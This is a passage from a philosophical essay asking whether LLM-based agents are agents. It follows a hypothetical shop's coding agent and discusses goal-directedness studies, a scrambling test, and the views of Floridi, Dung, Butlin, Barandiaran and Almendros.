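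*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) also separates goals from ability, by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has. For example, a model might be able to estimate a length accurately by averaging ten measurements, yet take only two when the estimate is one step in a larger task. It would score poorly for goal-directedness, however capable it was. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. Those models are well over a year old, so the finding may not hold for their successors.

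Both studies measure how well a model pursues a goal someone gives it. Franklin and Graesser require an agent to pursue its own agenda, but the shop's agent would work just as readily on the delivery pages if the owner asked it to. Training does give it some standards that don't come from the owner. For example, it might refuse to charge customers twice on purpose. The attraction of the useless key didn't come from the instructions either. But a standard instilled by training isn't obviously the model's own unless something is at stake for the model in meeting it.

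### What scrambling would do

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test, applied to the shop's agent, would replace the results of its searches and test purchases with results from other shops. The agent would probably fail to fix the fault and might add new ones. Its weights would be unaffected, since the task never alters the file that stores them.

The agent might even run longer with scrambled results, trying until its eight-hour limit when accurate results would have let it finish in three hours. If viability is how long the run lasts, the agent's information then has a value of minus five hours. By this measure it resembles the simulated agent that walks away from food, but its run with accurate results is shorter only because it succeeds and stops. Measuring viability by success at the task would make the value positive, but the goal would then come from outside the system, as it does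 in the calculations for drug-delivering synthetic cells.

An engineer could build an agent that had to earn the money for its own computing time and stopped for good when the money ran out. Scrambling its information would make it stop sooner. The engineer would have set the rule that the agent stops when it runs out of money, but Sowinski and colleagues also set the rule that their simulated forager dies when its tank is empty. Anyone who accepts that the forager has semantic information would have to accept that this agent does too.

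### Weights, run or product

Barandiaran and Almendros find it difficult to say what "the system" is in a model such as GPT. It could be the text passing through the model, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes. For the shop's agent, the main candidates are the weights, a single run, and the product a company keeps available to customers.

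| Condition | Weights alone | One run | Deployed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has memory of earlier events | No | Yes, in its context and notes | Yes, in stored notes |
| Changes its own rules | No | Arguably, through its notes | Its weights change only when the company retrains the model |
| Has and uses a model of its surroundings | May encode one, but does nothing with it until a computer runs it | Probably, at least in its notes | Probably, through its runs |
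| Controls its surroundings | No | Yes | Yes, through its runs |
| Needs information to go on existing | No | Usually not | Yes, over months |
| Maintains itself | No | No | Only if the company's staff are part of it |

The product needs information to survive because customers would stop paying for agents that never fixed anything, and the company would then withdraw them. Its survival depends on other people's decisions, but so does that of a baby, who gets food by crying. The important difference is that a baby also digests the food and builds its own tissues, whereas the company's staff do all the repairs to the product. If the staff count as part of the system, the system does maintain itself, but it is then a firm that uses language models, and few people would doubt that a firm can maintain itself.

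The run is the best candidate for an agent because it does the searching and testing. But a run is harder to identify as a single individual than an organism is. The same weights can serve thousands of runs at once, and the program could pass the notes to a different model halfway through the task. If the new model used them to fix the fault, it would be hard to say whether one agent or two had done the work.

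### Floridi, Dung and Butlin

Floridi thinks that these systems are agents but lack intelligence. According to Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, which announces one of his lectures, he holds that AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. In his view, AI can act successfully without intelligence, which people had assumed was necessary. This fits the conditions he proposed with Sanders, which don't include understanding. The shop's agent responds to results, takes many steps without a new prompt and revises how it works, so it meets those conditions at a suitable level of abstraction.

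One objection is that the conditions are too broad. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles also meet them but are not agents. Similarly, a run might be only part of what the shop owner is doing. Floridi could answer that a part can be an agent at one level of abstraction while the whole is an agent at another. This would fit his view, but it would make agency much less distinctive than people seem to assume when they ask whether AI has it.

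In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), Dung replaces the yes-or-no question with a profile of five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. He notes that ChatGPT starts acting only when prompted, and that language models without additions only produce text, so they lack efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. The shop's agent does have tools and changes the code itself. It still needs a first prompt but can then continue for hours. It can plan, if fetching a key to open a door is evidence of planning. Intentionality is the most doubtful dimension, because Dung suggests that acting for reasons may require being able to reflect on those reasons and endorse or reject them. A model can write a criticism of its own reasons, but it is unclear whether this is reflection.

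On this account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A bacterium starts moving without a prompt but can't plan, so neither it nor the shop's agent has more agency than the other. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also distinguishes several kinds and levels of agency. Such comparisons are informative, but they don't refute the view that AI systems aren't agents at all. Dung assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible because he thinks an account that excluded them couldn't explain how AI systems differ. Like Dennett, he attributes goals to a system wherever this helps to predict its behaviour, so his account doesn't require the goals to be the system's own.

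Patrick Butlin puts more weight on learning. As Dung reports, Butlin argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise its total reward over time, makes the system sensitive to what helps it get later rewards. Butlin says the system acts for reasons if it also represents the outcome of each action and that outcome's value, and uses this to choose. Dung replies that this shows only a sophisticated kind of goal-directedness, because the reasons must also be the system's own.

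Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning, so Butlin's argument could apply to some of these models, but most of the learning happens before any run begins. A run resembles one of Axelrod's strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, which plays well because an earlier process shaped it. Unlike those strategies, the run can learn a little from its own notes. If agency requires a system to have learned from the consequences of its own actions, it matters whether the training runs and the run in the shop belong to the same system.

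### The case against

Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models can count as agents if having a mind means drawing inferences from representations. They reject that view of the mind and apply the three conditions from the 2009 paper that Barandiaran wrote with Di Paolo and Rohde. In their view, a language model fails the condition of individuality because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. It fails the condition of normativity because its training goals come from outside and it isn't at risk of falling apart if it does the wrong thing. It partly fails the condition of asymmetry because it only responds to prompts. They call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks.

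The objection that models merely react is the weakest of these. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a model's output becomes part of its next input, and that memory and tools make it somewhat less passive. The shop's agent is less passive than a chatbot, since after the first hour it mostly responds to the results of its own earlier commands. They also say that a model never recognises a mistake unless someone prompts it, but the shop's agent undoes a change after its test purchase fails. They could reply that the test revealed the mistake, not the model, but people often find their mistakes in the same way.

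The claim that a model's activity doesn't affect it is true of the weights but not of the run, because the agent writes notes that alter what it does next. The run also contains something that decays, since findings drop out of the context as it fills unless the agent writes them down again. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a network of self-sustaining habits can give rise to norms. The agent's rewriting doesn't give rise to norms in this way, because a habit disappears if nothing sustains it, whereas the loop would run just as well if the agent lost all its notes. The agent would have to start its search again, and meanwhile the shop would go on charging people twice, which would be bad for the owner and the customers.
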